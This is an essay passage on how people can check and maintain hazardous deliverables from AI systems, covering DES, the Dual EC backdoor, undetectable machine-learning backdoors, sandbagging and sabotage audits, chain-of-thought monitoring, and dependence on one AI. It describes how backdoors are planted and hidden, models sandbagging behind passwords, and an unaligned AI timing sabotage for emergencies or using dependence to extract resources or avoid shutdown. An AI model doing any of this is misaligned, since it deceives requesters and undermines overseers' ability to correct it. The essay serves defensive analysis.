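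The contest's organizers knew about this and reported it openly, and Shor's algorithm can tolerate such errors. For a program that must never fail, the owner should publish the fingerprint before anyone can know the public random number used to draw the tests.

### Two months

The circuits effectively stopped being secret on 1 June 2026, when Schrottenloher (2026) published a full design and its code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. His design used about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He tested it on 10,000 random inputs without a failure.

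The most resource-intensive part of point addition is a division, which earlier designs carried out with a version of Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors. The usual version keeps two sets of numbers in memory at once. Schrottenloher's circuit runs the algorithm on one set, records the operation used at each step, and then applies the same operations to the other set, which saves many qubits.

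The idea came from Google's own researchers. Craig Gidney, who had discovered the more efficient circuits, explained this the same day in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He says that four months before the announcement, his team had described the technique in a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm. Anyone who read it could work out the rest, and the team "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". The published resource counts were also a clue. Trail of Bits had inferred from the qubit count that, if Google used one standard method of division, it must have found a way to avoid about 512 extra qubits.

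More than a hundred people and their AI agents took part in the contest, and one of its organizers, Justin Drake, co-wrote the Google paper. By 26 July the best entry had cut the product of qubits and gates to less than half of Google's figure. That entry solves a slightly easier problem, because it assumes one of the two points is known in advance. The adapted version drops this assumption, but nobody has yet assembled it into a complete attack.

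| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Secret |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Secret |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 claimed, about 6 million in fact | Public, can't run |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Public |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Public |
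| Long and colleagues, best entry by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million | Public |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Public |

### Was it right to withhold them?

Babbush and colleagues defended their secrecy by comparing it to the time researchers give vendors to repair software flaws. Elliptic curves are unusually hard to repair, because every wallet, website and device that relies on them has to change. Babbush and colleagues feared that detailed circuits would help attackers in the meantime. They also thought silence would be dangerous, since people who overestimate the resources an attack needs will put off the repair. And they worried that numbers without evidence could cause a panic about cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on public confidence. The proof was meant to give the public reliable numbers while keeping the circuits from attackers. Babbush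 and Neven (2026) add in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and they urge other teams to follow its example.

Gidney had wanted to publish the circuits, but others objected and he accepted the proof as a compromise. By June he thought this was a mistake that should not be repeated. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing it could multiply their number by a hundred. These people also know that a solution exists, which is the point Wiener made about the atomic bomb. Criminals and spies can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the secret. He concluded that the benefits were negligible and that researchers should simply publish.

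The two months are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the team had already published the key idea. A method whose key idea was unpublished might stay secret longer, although Gidney doubts that it would stay secret for long. The elliptic-curve case also favored secrecy because defenders don't need the circuits to switch to cryptography that quantum computers can't break. Trail of Bits objects that defenders often need the technical details, which is true when they have to fix a software flaw.

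The better argument against withholding the circuits is that only an organization with a large quantum computer could run them, and it would surely employ people as capable as Schrottenloher. So the secrecy worked only against those who couldn't have mounted the attack anyway. It also had to last until the repair was finished, and Google's target for its migration is 2029, about three years after the announcement.

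But Gidney compares the proof with open publication. If the real alternative was to say nothing, the proof helped the people planning the migration. It gave them a resource estimate they could partly check for themselves, two months before anyone published a circuit to support it.

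## Telling a withheld method from sabotage

An AI commits *sabotage* when it puts a defect into a deliverable on purpose. The hardest kind to find is a *backdoor*, hidden behavior that appears only on a trigger known to whoever planted it. Random tests almost never hit the trigger, so a checker would normally read the derivation and ask why each part is there. The checker can't do this if the requester withholds the derivation to protect know-how. An unexplained table of settings may keep a thief from learning the method, but it also makes a trigger easier to hide.

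If everyone knows that the AI is honest, withholding a method doesn't conflict with ruling out sabotage. The requester can ask the AI whether the deliverable contains a planted defect and believe its yes-or-no answer, which reveals at most one bit of information. But she often doubts the AI's honesty, and then she can't tell whether an unexplained part protects a method or hides a defect.

The NSA never explained its repair of SHA-0, and it also left the public to judge two other designs without an explanation. The secrecy protected a powerful method of attack in one case and very probably a backdoor in the other.

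### The tables inside DES

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and it became the US national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, including eight tables called S-boxes that each turn six bits into four. It did not publish the reasons for the numbers in the tables, and many people suspected a trap door.

A member of the IBM team finally gave the reasons in 1994. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained that the team had designed the tables to resist an attack now called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen. DES mixes each message with the secret key *k* by an operation ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The key then cancels out of the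 difference between two messages *a* and *b*:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

An attacker can follow the difference between two inputs through the cipher without knowing the key, until it reaches a table. If the table often turns that difference into the same output difference, he can guess what comes next, and enough correct guesses reveal the key.

The designers made such guesses unreliable. For any input difference, a table has 32 pairs of inputs, and they allowed at most 8 of those pairs to give the same output difference. A guess is therefore right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced differences to spread to more tables. In the best pattern left to the attacker, the difference passes through three tables in every second round, and his guess is right with probability 35/8192. He has to predict 12 of the 16 rounds, so he needs this to happen six times:

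(35/8192)⁶ ≈ 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴

The attack needs that many chosen messages, and Coppersmith considered it infeasible to get anyone to encrypt them all. The designers kept their criteria secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers.

Outsiders could assess parts of the design before 1994. By 1976 researchers at Stanford had worked out several of the criteria from the tables alone. They could tell that the numbers had been chosen carefully, but that would be expected of either a protection or a trap. They could also judge whether the key was long enough, which didn't depend on the tables. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every 56-bit key in about a day.

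Biham and Shamir rediscovered the attack and described it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993). They found that almost any change to the structure of DES makes the cipher much weaker, so a suspicious bank that replaced the tables with its own in 1977 would probably have weakened its own encryption. Shortly before their book went to press, Coppersmith told them that his team had known of the attack since 1974, but he wouldn't say whether it was the strongest one the team knew.

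Once Coppersmith had published the criteria, anyone could check the tables against them instead of taking his word. That doesn't prove that the designers had no further purpose. The criteria also had an unintentional gap. They stopped any single output bit of a table from following its inputs too closely but, as far as Coppersmith recalled, didn't cover combinations of output bits. He wrote that a rule covering combinations would have made DES more resistant to linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack that needs less text than differential cryptanalysis. If the criteria had been public, somebody might have noticed the gap earlier.

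### The unexplained point in Dual EC

In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard for random number generators, which computers use to make secret keys. One of its four generators, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the NSA. Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, and the standard did not explain where *Q* came from.

The origin of *Q* matters because of how the generator works.

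1. It holds a secret number *s*. It computes the point *sQ* and outputs most of that point's first coordinate.
2. It also computes *sP*, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number.
3. Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. When he sees an output, he tries the 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits until he has the point *sQ*.
4. He multiplies it by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, he now has the next secret number and can predict everything the generator will produce.

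Nobody can feasibly find *d* from *P* and *Q* with an ordinary computer, for the same reason that nobody can work out a Bitcoin user's private key from the public one. But whoever made *Q* could have computed it from a number he chose, in which case he would know *d*, and *Q* would look the same either way.

Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* at a conference in August 2007. They tested it by replacing *Q* with a point whose secret number they knew, and found that 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the generator's internal state. They said in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of intentionally including a backdoor. They didn't know how *Q* had been chosen, so they couldn't tell whether the designer knew the secret number.

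Outsiders did have other reasons for suspicion. The generator was thousands of times slower than its alternatives, and two papers in 2006 had shown that its output was biased. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised people not to use it under any circumstances and named two other generators in the same standard as replacements. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it did not withdraw the algorithm.

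*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) collects evidence that outsiders could not see at the time. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague where *Q* came from. The colleague answered that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that a standard procedure could also generate it, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had found the attack by January 2005 and quietly applied for a patent on ways to exploit the backdoor and ways to avoid it. Ferguson reported the attack to a standards body that year. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

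In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of its products. NIST removed the generator from its standard only after these reports.

A former technical director at the NSA gave an innocent explanation in 2014, saying the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. That is hard to reconcile with the payment to RSA. It also doesn't explain why products had to use the NSA's points to get government certification, even though the standard told users how to generate their own. Still, nobody outside the agency has produced the number *d*, so the evidence comes from documents and conduct, not mathematics.

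### Would a random replacement do as well?

| | The DES tables | The point *Q* in Dual EC |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers withheld | The criteria for the numbers | How they chose the point |
| Know-how in the choice | A powerful, unpublished attack | None |
| Effect of a random replacement | A weaker cipher | The same generator without the backdoor |
| What outsiders could show at first | Somebody had chosen the numbers carefully | A backdoor was possible |
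| What later evidence supports | Protection | Sabotage |

The third row would have helped most at the time. Good DES tables are rare, so choosing them took know-how that an honest designer had reason to protect. Almost any point would have served as *Q*, so an honest designer could have explained where it came from without revealing any know-how.

One can put this in terms of odds. An omission changes the odds of sabotage by the rule

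odds after = odds before × P(omission | sabotage) / P(omission | honesty)

Suppose someone initially puts the chance of sabotage at 1 in 100. With DES, an honest designer who knew of the attack would have withheld the criteria as surely as a dishonest one, so the omission shouldn't change her estimate. With *Q*, perhaps one honest designer in twenty would refuse to explain the choice of point, out of habit or bureaucratic caution. If a dishonest designer would always refuse, a refusal is 20 times as likely from a dishonest designer as from an honest one, and it raises the chance of sabotage to about 17%. This is far from proof, but it is reason enough to switch to another generator when switching has no drawbacks.

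When a requester orders the omission herself, honest and dishonest AIs both comply, so the ratio is 1 again. She learns more if she lets the AI explain anything that contains no hazardous know-how and then looks at what it still declines to explain.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company can plant a backdoor that the bank has no practical way of detecting. The paper gives two constructions, which rest on different assumptions.

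One of them works with any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a signature check to the model. If part of a loan application is a valid signature on the rest, the check overrides the model's decision. The company can then sell customers small changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantee approval.

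A bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions can't tell this model from the same model without the signature check. Even with the whole file, it can't feasibly find an application on which the two would differ. An engineer who reads the file might notice the check, though, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it.

Their other construction survives a complete inspection, but it covers only special kinds of model. In the main example, the decision on an application *x* is the sign of

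Σ over *i* of *wᵢ* · cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*))

An honest trainer draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and then fits the weights *wᵢ* to the data. A dishonest one draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. If he adds his key to an application, the angle in every cosine shifts by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this flips the sign of the whole sum and reverses the decision. To tell the doctored numbers from ordinary random ones, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems, and much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on those problems being hard.

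This trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data except for the random numbers, so a full account of the training method would not expose him. As with Dual EC, the defect is in numbers that look arbitrary, and only the person who planted the defect knows how those numbers are related.

The second theorem is far from covering today's large models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any network that its maker obfuscates after training, but the kind of obfuscation required is still impractical. The signature construction has no such restriction, so in theory a backdoor could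 already escape detection by anyone who can test a deliverable but not inspect its internals.

### What auditors find with more access

A requester can also audit the AI instead of its deliverable. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that before a model's release, outside auditors can generally only send it prompts, although people have called for deeper access. Several experiments show how much deeper access would help.

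For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors each, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at the behavior. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. Its best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. No tool that read or altered the model's internal workings did as well, and one reduced success to 22.3%. The agent was a small model and often failed to use good evidence that its tools had found, so more access is of little use to an auditor who can't interpret the evidence.

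*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect AI models that were sandbagging, or hiding an ability. A sandbagging AI could present a deliberately poor result as its best work. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. It gave the other three odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three other models. After 80 more hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average, though five models are too few to measure a success rate.

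Auditors also do badly when they have the complete derivation. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert carried out ten research projects honestly and then repeated them with sabotage meant to change the main conclusion, producing 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors made 104 audits, each of a single record. They had the final report, all the code, a log of every file change and command, AI assistance, unlimited computing for their own experiments, and 90 minutes of working time.

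The auditors gave a randomly chosen sabotaged record a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They fully identified 17% of the planted flaws they encountered, and no auditor even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws. False alarms were also common. If 1% of real projects contained sabotage, only about 1.6% of the projects such auditors flagged would be sabotaged.

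This suggests that a requester who redacts a derivation may be giving up less protection than she thinks. But the study had no group with redacted records, so it can't show how much the full ones helped. Ninety minutes is also far less than the weeks Anthropic's researchers spent checking the attack on weakened AES. AI auditors are improving. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws and GPT-6 Astra 26%, although neither could run experiments. Different auditors also noticed different flaws. With half marks for partial answers, the average human audit scored 22%, while the best answers from all the audits of a record together scored 47%. A requester could let several AI auditors read the full derivation on an isolated computer and release only their verdicts, as she might with cleared reviewers.

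### When the AI explains itself

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An AI that plans to insert a defect may reveal the plan there. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts OpenAI's statement that a monitor reading its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face if it had been running.

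This helps only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after mistakes are inserted, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning. A model can also appear faithful while leaving out a factor that affected its answer, as a saboteur would.

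The latest models are harder to monitor in this way. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also reported that Astra could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. These are the companies' own measurements, and outsiders mostly can't repeat them, but the companies had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

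Auditors who can only send prompts also depend on what a model says. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that how often models with a planted bias stated that bias correlated closely (0.79) with how often an auditing agent discovered it. Success at catching models that state their bias is therefore a poor guide to catching one that doesn't.

Publishing the reasoning behind a hazardous deliverable could teach readers the method while leaving out any sabotage. Requesters should therefore treat the reasoning as part of the derivation, and look for disclosures that would expose a defect without explaining how to produce the result.

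### Constants from a public procedure

If a deliverable contains numbers that could take any value, someone other than the AI should choose them. Certicom's patent application described a way to do this for Dual EC, which is to hash an arbitrary string and use the result as the first coordinate of *Q*. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and since the hash determines the point, its maker can't calculate it from a secret number instead. This reveals no know-how, because choosing the point requires none.

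The procedure is weaker if the AI picks the string. Suppose one constant in a million is weak in a way that only the AI knows. The AI can then try about a million innocent-looking strings until one yields a weak constant. Drawing the string jointly prevents this.

1. The AI picks a random string and publishes its hash.
2. The requester picks another random string and announces it.
3. The AI reveals its string, and the requester checks it against the hash.
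4. Both strings together go through a public hash function, which produces the constants.

Neither side can steer the result if the other chose at random. The AI could still refuse to reveal its string if the outcome is unfavorable, in which case the requester should reject the deliverable.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest similar remedies for the random numbers used in training, together with a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. They caution that this works when the client knows how to train the model and lacks only the computers. It is much harder when the client is paying for expertise, as is usually the case when someone asks an AI for a result she couldn't have found herself. A joint draw also wouldn't work for the DES tables or the furnace temperature for an alloy, because a random choice would ruin them.

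### A stated purpose for each part

For those parts, the AI can explain what each one is for without revealing how it found the values. Coppersmith's team could have announced that the tables protected against an unpublished attack and listed some of the tests the tables passed. This might have revealed less than the NSA feared. The Stanford researchers had several of the criteria by 1976, yet nobody published the full attack until around 1990. A foreign agency, though, might have understood the same clues sooner and kept quiet.

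A false purpose is easy to invent, but outsiders can test it. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal to make computers exchange longer random strings when they open a secure connection. The stated reason was that the existing 224 bits were too few for "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and colleagues observe that cryptographers don't commonly use this phrase and that no known attack comes close to exploiting the 224 bits. But the longer strings cut the work of exploiting Dual EC from about 2³¹ steps to 2¹⁵.

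When a step has a stated purpose, a checker can also look for a simpler way to achieve it. In 2007, NIST added a step to Dual EC, officially to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's internal state. The step also made the backdoor work in many cases where it had failed before. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster change that would have given the full protection without helping the backdoor. Even a checker who knew nothing about the backdoor would have been right to ask why the designers preferred the slower version.

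### An independent second solution

The requester can also give the same job to another AI, preferably from a different company, and compare the answers without having to read either derivation. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the sabotage was supposed to change each project's main conclusion, but each auditor saw only one record of a project. Anyone who had compared the honest and sabotaged reports would have had good reason to look further wherever the conclusions differed. The requester still wouldn't know which report was wrong, and honest researchers disagree too, so she might need a third report.

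Comparing two programs on random inputs won't reveal a backdoor, but the recipient can guard against one without finding its trigger by running both programs and having a person decide whenever they disagree. Suppose a bank runs two loan models from unrelated companies, and they disagree on 3% of honest applications, which staff review by hand. If someone uses a backdoor in one model to get a bad loan approved, the other model will usually refuse it, so staff will review that application too.

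Comparing solutions from two independent AIs reveals little to people, although it leaves a second AI company with a record of a hazardous request. It works less well for objects than for programs, since two good recipes for the same alloy may have almost nothing in common. Two copies of one model don't count as independent, because both might plant the same defect. For the hardest problems, perhaps only one AI can find a solution, which leaves the requester nothing to compare it with.

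## Depending on the AI that made the deliverable

If only one AI could solve a problem, it may also be the only one that can repair the solution. Suppose a company has made turbine blades from an AI's recipe for two years, and then the mine that supplied one of the metals closes. Ore from the new mine contains a trace impurity, and the blades begin to crack. The engineer can't work out from the recipe what to change, so she sends the AI her measurements and gets a new recipe. A year later a customer wants the engine to burn a different fuel, and she has to ask the AI again.

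This can go on as long as the company sells blades, even if the AI is honest and always available. By asking for a recipe without reasons, she kept the know-how away from her staff and left it with the AI.

### What a program's text leaves out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described the same predicament among human programmers. He concluded that, because people have to modify programs as their needs change, a programmer's main product is an understanding of how the program solves the problem, which he called a *theory*, and that the program itself is secondary.

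Naur considers a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they ask for a change that nobody can make intelligently.

One of Naur's examples is a *compiler*, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One team wrote it, and a second team set out to extend it. Naur says the second team was highly motivated and had the compiler's full text and documentation. In several major cases, it still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, and it overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The original team saw the problem instantly and found simple solutions within the existing structure.

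A requester with a narrow artifact has less to work with than that second team, and by Naur's definition, her program is alive only while she can reach the AI.

His example concerns people, but a capable AI might work out a compiler's theory from its text in an afternoon. That wouldn't help much in a hazardous field, because if any good AI can learn enough from the artifact to repair it, a thief's AI can learn the method too. To let someone else repair a hazardous artifact safely, the requester has to give them something a thief doesn't have.

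### Fogbank

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed a material called Fogbank to extend the life of the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, NNSA recognized that it "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to make Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and NNSA spent $69 million to address the production problems.

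Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. NNSA had planned to build a new plant early, test the process in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an alternative material. It opened the new plant about a year late, partly because the schedule was unrealistic, and didn't use the pilot plant as planned. GAO thought NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost by following its plan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which was arguing against a senator's case for new weapons and facilities, blamed poor planning and management at least as much as the lack of trained staff.

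Even on that reading, a government that knew what it lacked and had a plan to recover it still finished a year late. A company that never knew how its alloy works would have less warning and no former experts to call.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

The company might fall back on its old process if its staff can still run it. People can lose a skill they once had, or fail to acquire one because an AI does the work from the start. The requester wants her staff not to acquire the hazardous know-how, but she does want them to learn harmless skills, such as judging a casting or finding a fault, which they will need when something breaks.

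The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. The doctors then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

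This before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland had suspended its screening program, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Even when using the tool, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. Their skill may have dropped by more than the tool could restore, or the patients or the workload may have changed.

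*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, also treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation.

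A temporary loss of skill would still hurt a company whose AI disappears without notice, because its staff would be at their worst in the first days. All these doctors also kept examining patients throughout, whereas metalworkers whose company has scrapped its old process get no practice.

There is stronger evidence that people fail to learn what an AI does for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a code library that none of them had used. A random half had an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

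Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four developers who only had it write code averaged 39%, while two who had it write code and then asked about it averaged 86%. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the questions may not explain the difference. Still, anyone who receives an artifact without an explanation is in a similar position to the first group.

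Anthropic ran the experiment with GPT-4o, now an old model, and cautions that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict lasting skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's immediate work without improving what they can later do alone, but it doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

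### When the supply stops

In June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, Anthropic couldn't check anyone's nationality, so it cut off everyone. It also withdrew Mythos 5, a more powerful model available only to approved users.

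According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the flaw narrow and objected to the recall, but complied. Its customers had no say, and those who had done nothing wrong lost access too.

Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with new restrictions. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Anthropic had added a filter that blocks sensitive requests before they reach the model, and had warned that it might also block some legitimate coding. One benchmark group said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently verified this. Such filters are a particular problem for the owner of a hazardous artifact, because a request to repair it may look like a request for the hazard.

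The price can change too. According to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), Anthropic planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions a week after its return and charge by use instead. After subscribers complained, it gave them a few more days.

A supplier may also choose to suspend service. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause tool-using inference, in which a model acts through other software, for its most capable models. If such a pause covers customers, anyone whose artifact needs one of those models has to wait until the company is satisfied with its safeguards.

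How much an interruption matters depends on how often the artifact needs repair. Suppose repairs come up at random, on average λ times a year, and the AI is unavailable for *D* days. At least one repair comes up during the interruption with probability

1 − e^(−λ*D*/365)

During a 19-day interruption, the chance of needing a repair is about 10% for an artifact that needs two repairs a year, and about 46% for one that needs a repair every month. The owner of the second artifact should plan for this as a likely event.

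### Repairs from an unaligned AI

An *unaligned* AI pursues goals that its users wouldn't endorse. Each repair gives it another opportunity for sabotage, and it can choose when to act. Suppose a month of checking catches 90% of planted defects, but a single day catches only 20%. The original recipe gets the full month. Two years later the plant has stopped and every day costs money, so the new recipe gets one day. By waiting for the emergency, the AI raises the chance that its defect goes undetected from 10% to 80%.

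The AI could also cause the emergency by designing a blade that cracks after two years. The company may blame ordinary wear and return to the AI for a repair. It can protect itself by deciding in advance not to use any repair without the full check, and by keeping enough spare blades to wait for the result.

Dependence also gives the AI bargaining power. Suppose the company loses $1 million for every day without blades, and another supplier would need 60 days and $5 million to develop a substitute. If the AI refuses to help, the company would lose $65 million, so the company has reason to accept any terms that cost less than that. The AI might ask for more computing power or fewer audits. If the company had enough spare blades for 50 days, the refusal would cost it only $15 million.

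Dependence on the AI may protect it even if it asks for nothing. If auditors find signs of sabotage elsewhere, the managers should consider shutting the AI down, but they will hesitate if a dozen plants depend on it for repairs. This argument rests on incentives, and it also applies to people. Even if the AI is honest, the firm that runs it has the same power and can use that power to raise the price.

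### Spares and simpler artifacts

Spare blades give the company time without giving its own staff any know-how. NNSA got through another shortage, on the B61 bomb, partly by chance. It had planned to reuse an existing material, but tests showed that it couldn't, and it then failed to produce a substitute. According to GAO, NNSA met its schedule because officials relaxed some objectives enough for the original material to be usable, decommissioned bombs supplied more of it, and the agency had fewer bombs to refurbish.

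A requester can stockpile spares. If her deliverable is a program, she can keep the last working version and a computer that runs it. Spares are less useful when conditions change. For example, spare blades made for an old fuel may all fail in a new engine.

She could also ask for a simpler artifact that her staff can adjust themselves, perhaps an alloy of three metals instead of ten that lasts half as long. NNSA eventually developed an alternative to Fogbank that was cheaper and easier to make, but only at a late stage. A simpler artifact can also be easier for a thief to understand, so this approach is safest when the simpler version relies on know-how that is already public. She then loses some performance but doesn't expose the secret.

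### A sealed derivation

If the requester has stored the full derivation under a key split among custodians, the custodians can open it for a repair when the AI is unavailable. Everyone who reads it learns the whole method, so the custodians should agree beforehand on when to open it, for example if the artifact has failed and the AI has been unavailable for 30 days.

Naur's argument gives reason to doubt how much this would help. In Barn and Clark's summary, he holds that a new team can't revive a dead program from its documentation alone, and should attempt a revival only in exceptional circumstances. People who open the derivation for the first time during an emergency may spend months learning the background knowledge it assumes. The derivation may also be out of date, since every repair changes the artifact. A dishonest AI could also have left out something essential.

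A rehearsal would reveal such problems early. The custodians could load the derivation onto an isolated computer with a different AI, give that AI a made-up fault to repair, and test the repaired artifact. They would then erase everything except the test result, so people would learn little beyond whether the repair worked. If the other AI fails, engineers working in a hurry would probably struggle with the derivation too.

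### People who know the method

Some repairs take hands-on skill that a document can't teach. A small trained group can preserve that skill and judge whether the AI's own repairs make sense, but every member then knows the method. If each insider has a 2% chance of leaking it, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of five people does is about 10%. If one member is replaced every year, fifteen people will know the method after ten years, and the chance rises to 26%.

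The group has to do some of the repairs itself. If its members only watch the AI work, they may learn little, like the developers who let the assistant write their code. The requester can limit what members learn by training them only on the part of the process that fails most often, but they will then be unable to repair the other parts.

### A second supplier

A second AI company could maintain its own solution to the same problem. No additional people would need to learn the method, but a second company would hold a record of it. If each company is unavailable 5% of the time and their interruptions are independent, both are unavailable 0.25% of the time. The interruptions may not be independent, because one government order could stop both companies. Anthropic said that applying the standard used for Fable 5 to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

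A requester can reduce her dependence on the provider by running an open-weight model on her own computers. Once she has downloaded it, nobody can easily withdraw it or change its filter or price. A thief can download the same model, so she should test whether it can repair the artifact without help. If it can, the artifact already reveals too much. If it can do so only with the sealed derivation, she can use it for repairs, but a thief without the key can't. That is probably the best available combination of independence and secrecy for a program, but for an alloy she still needs people who can cast it.

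### Deliverables that don't last

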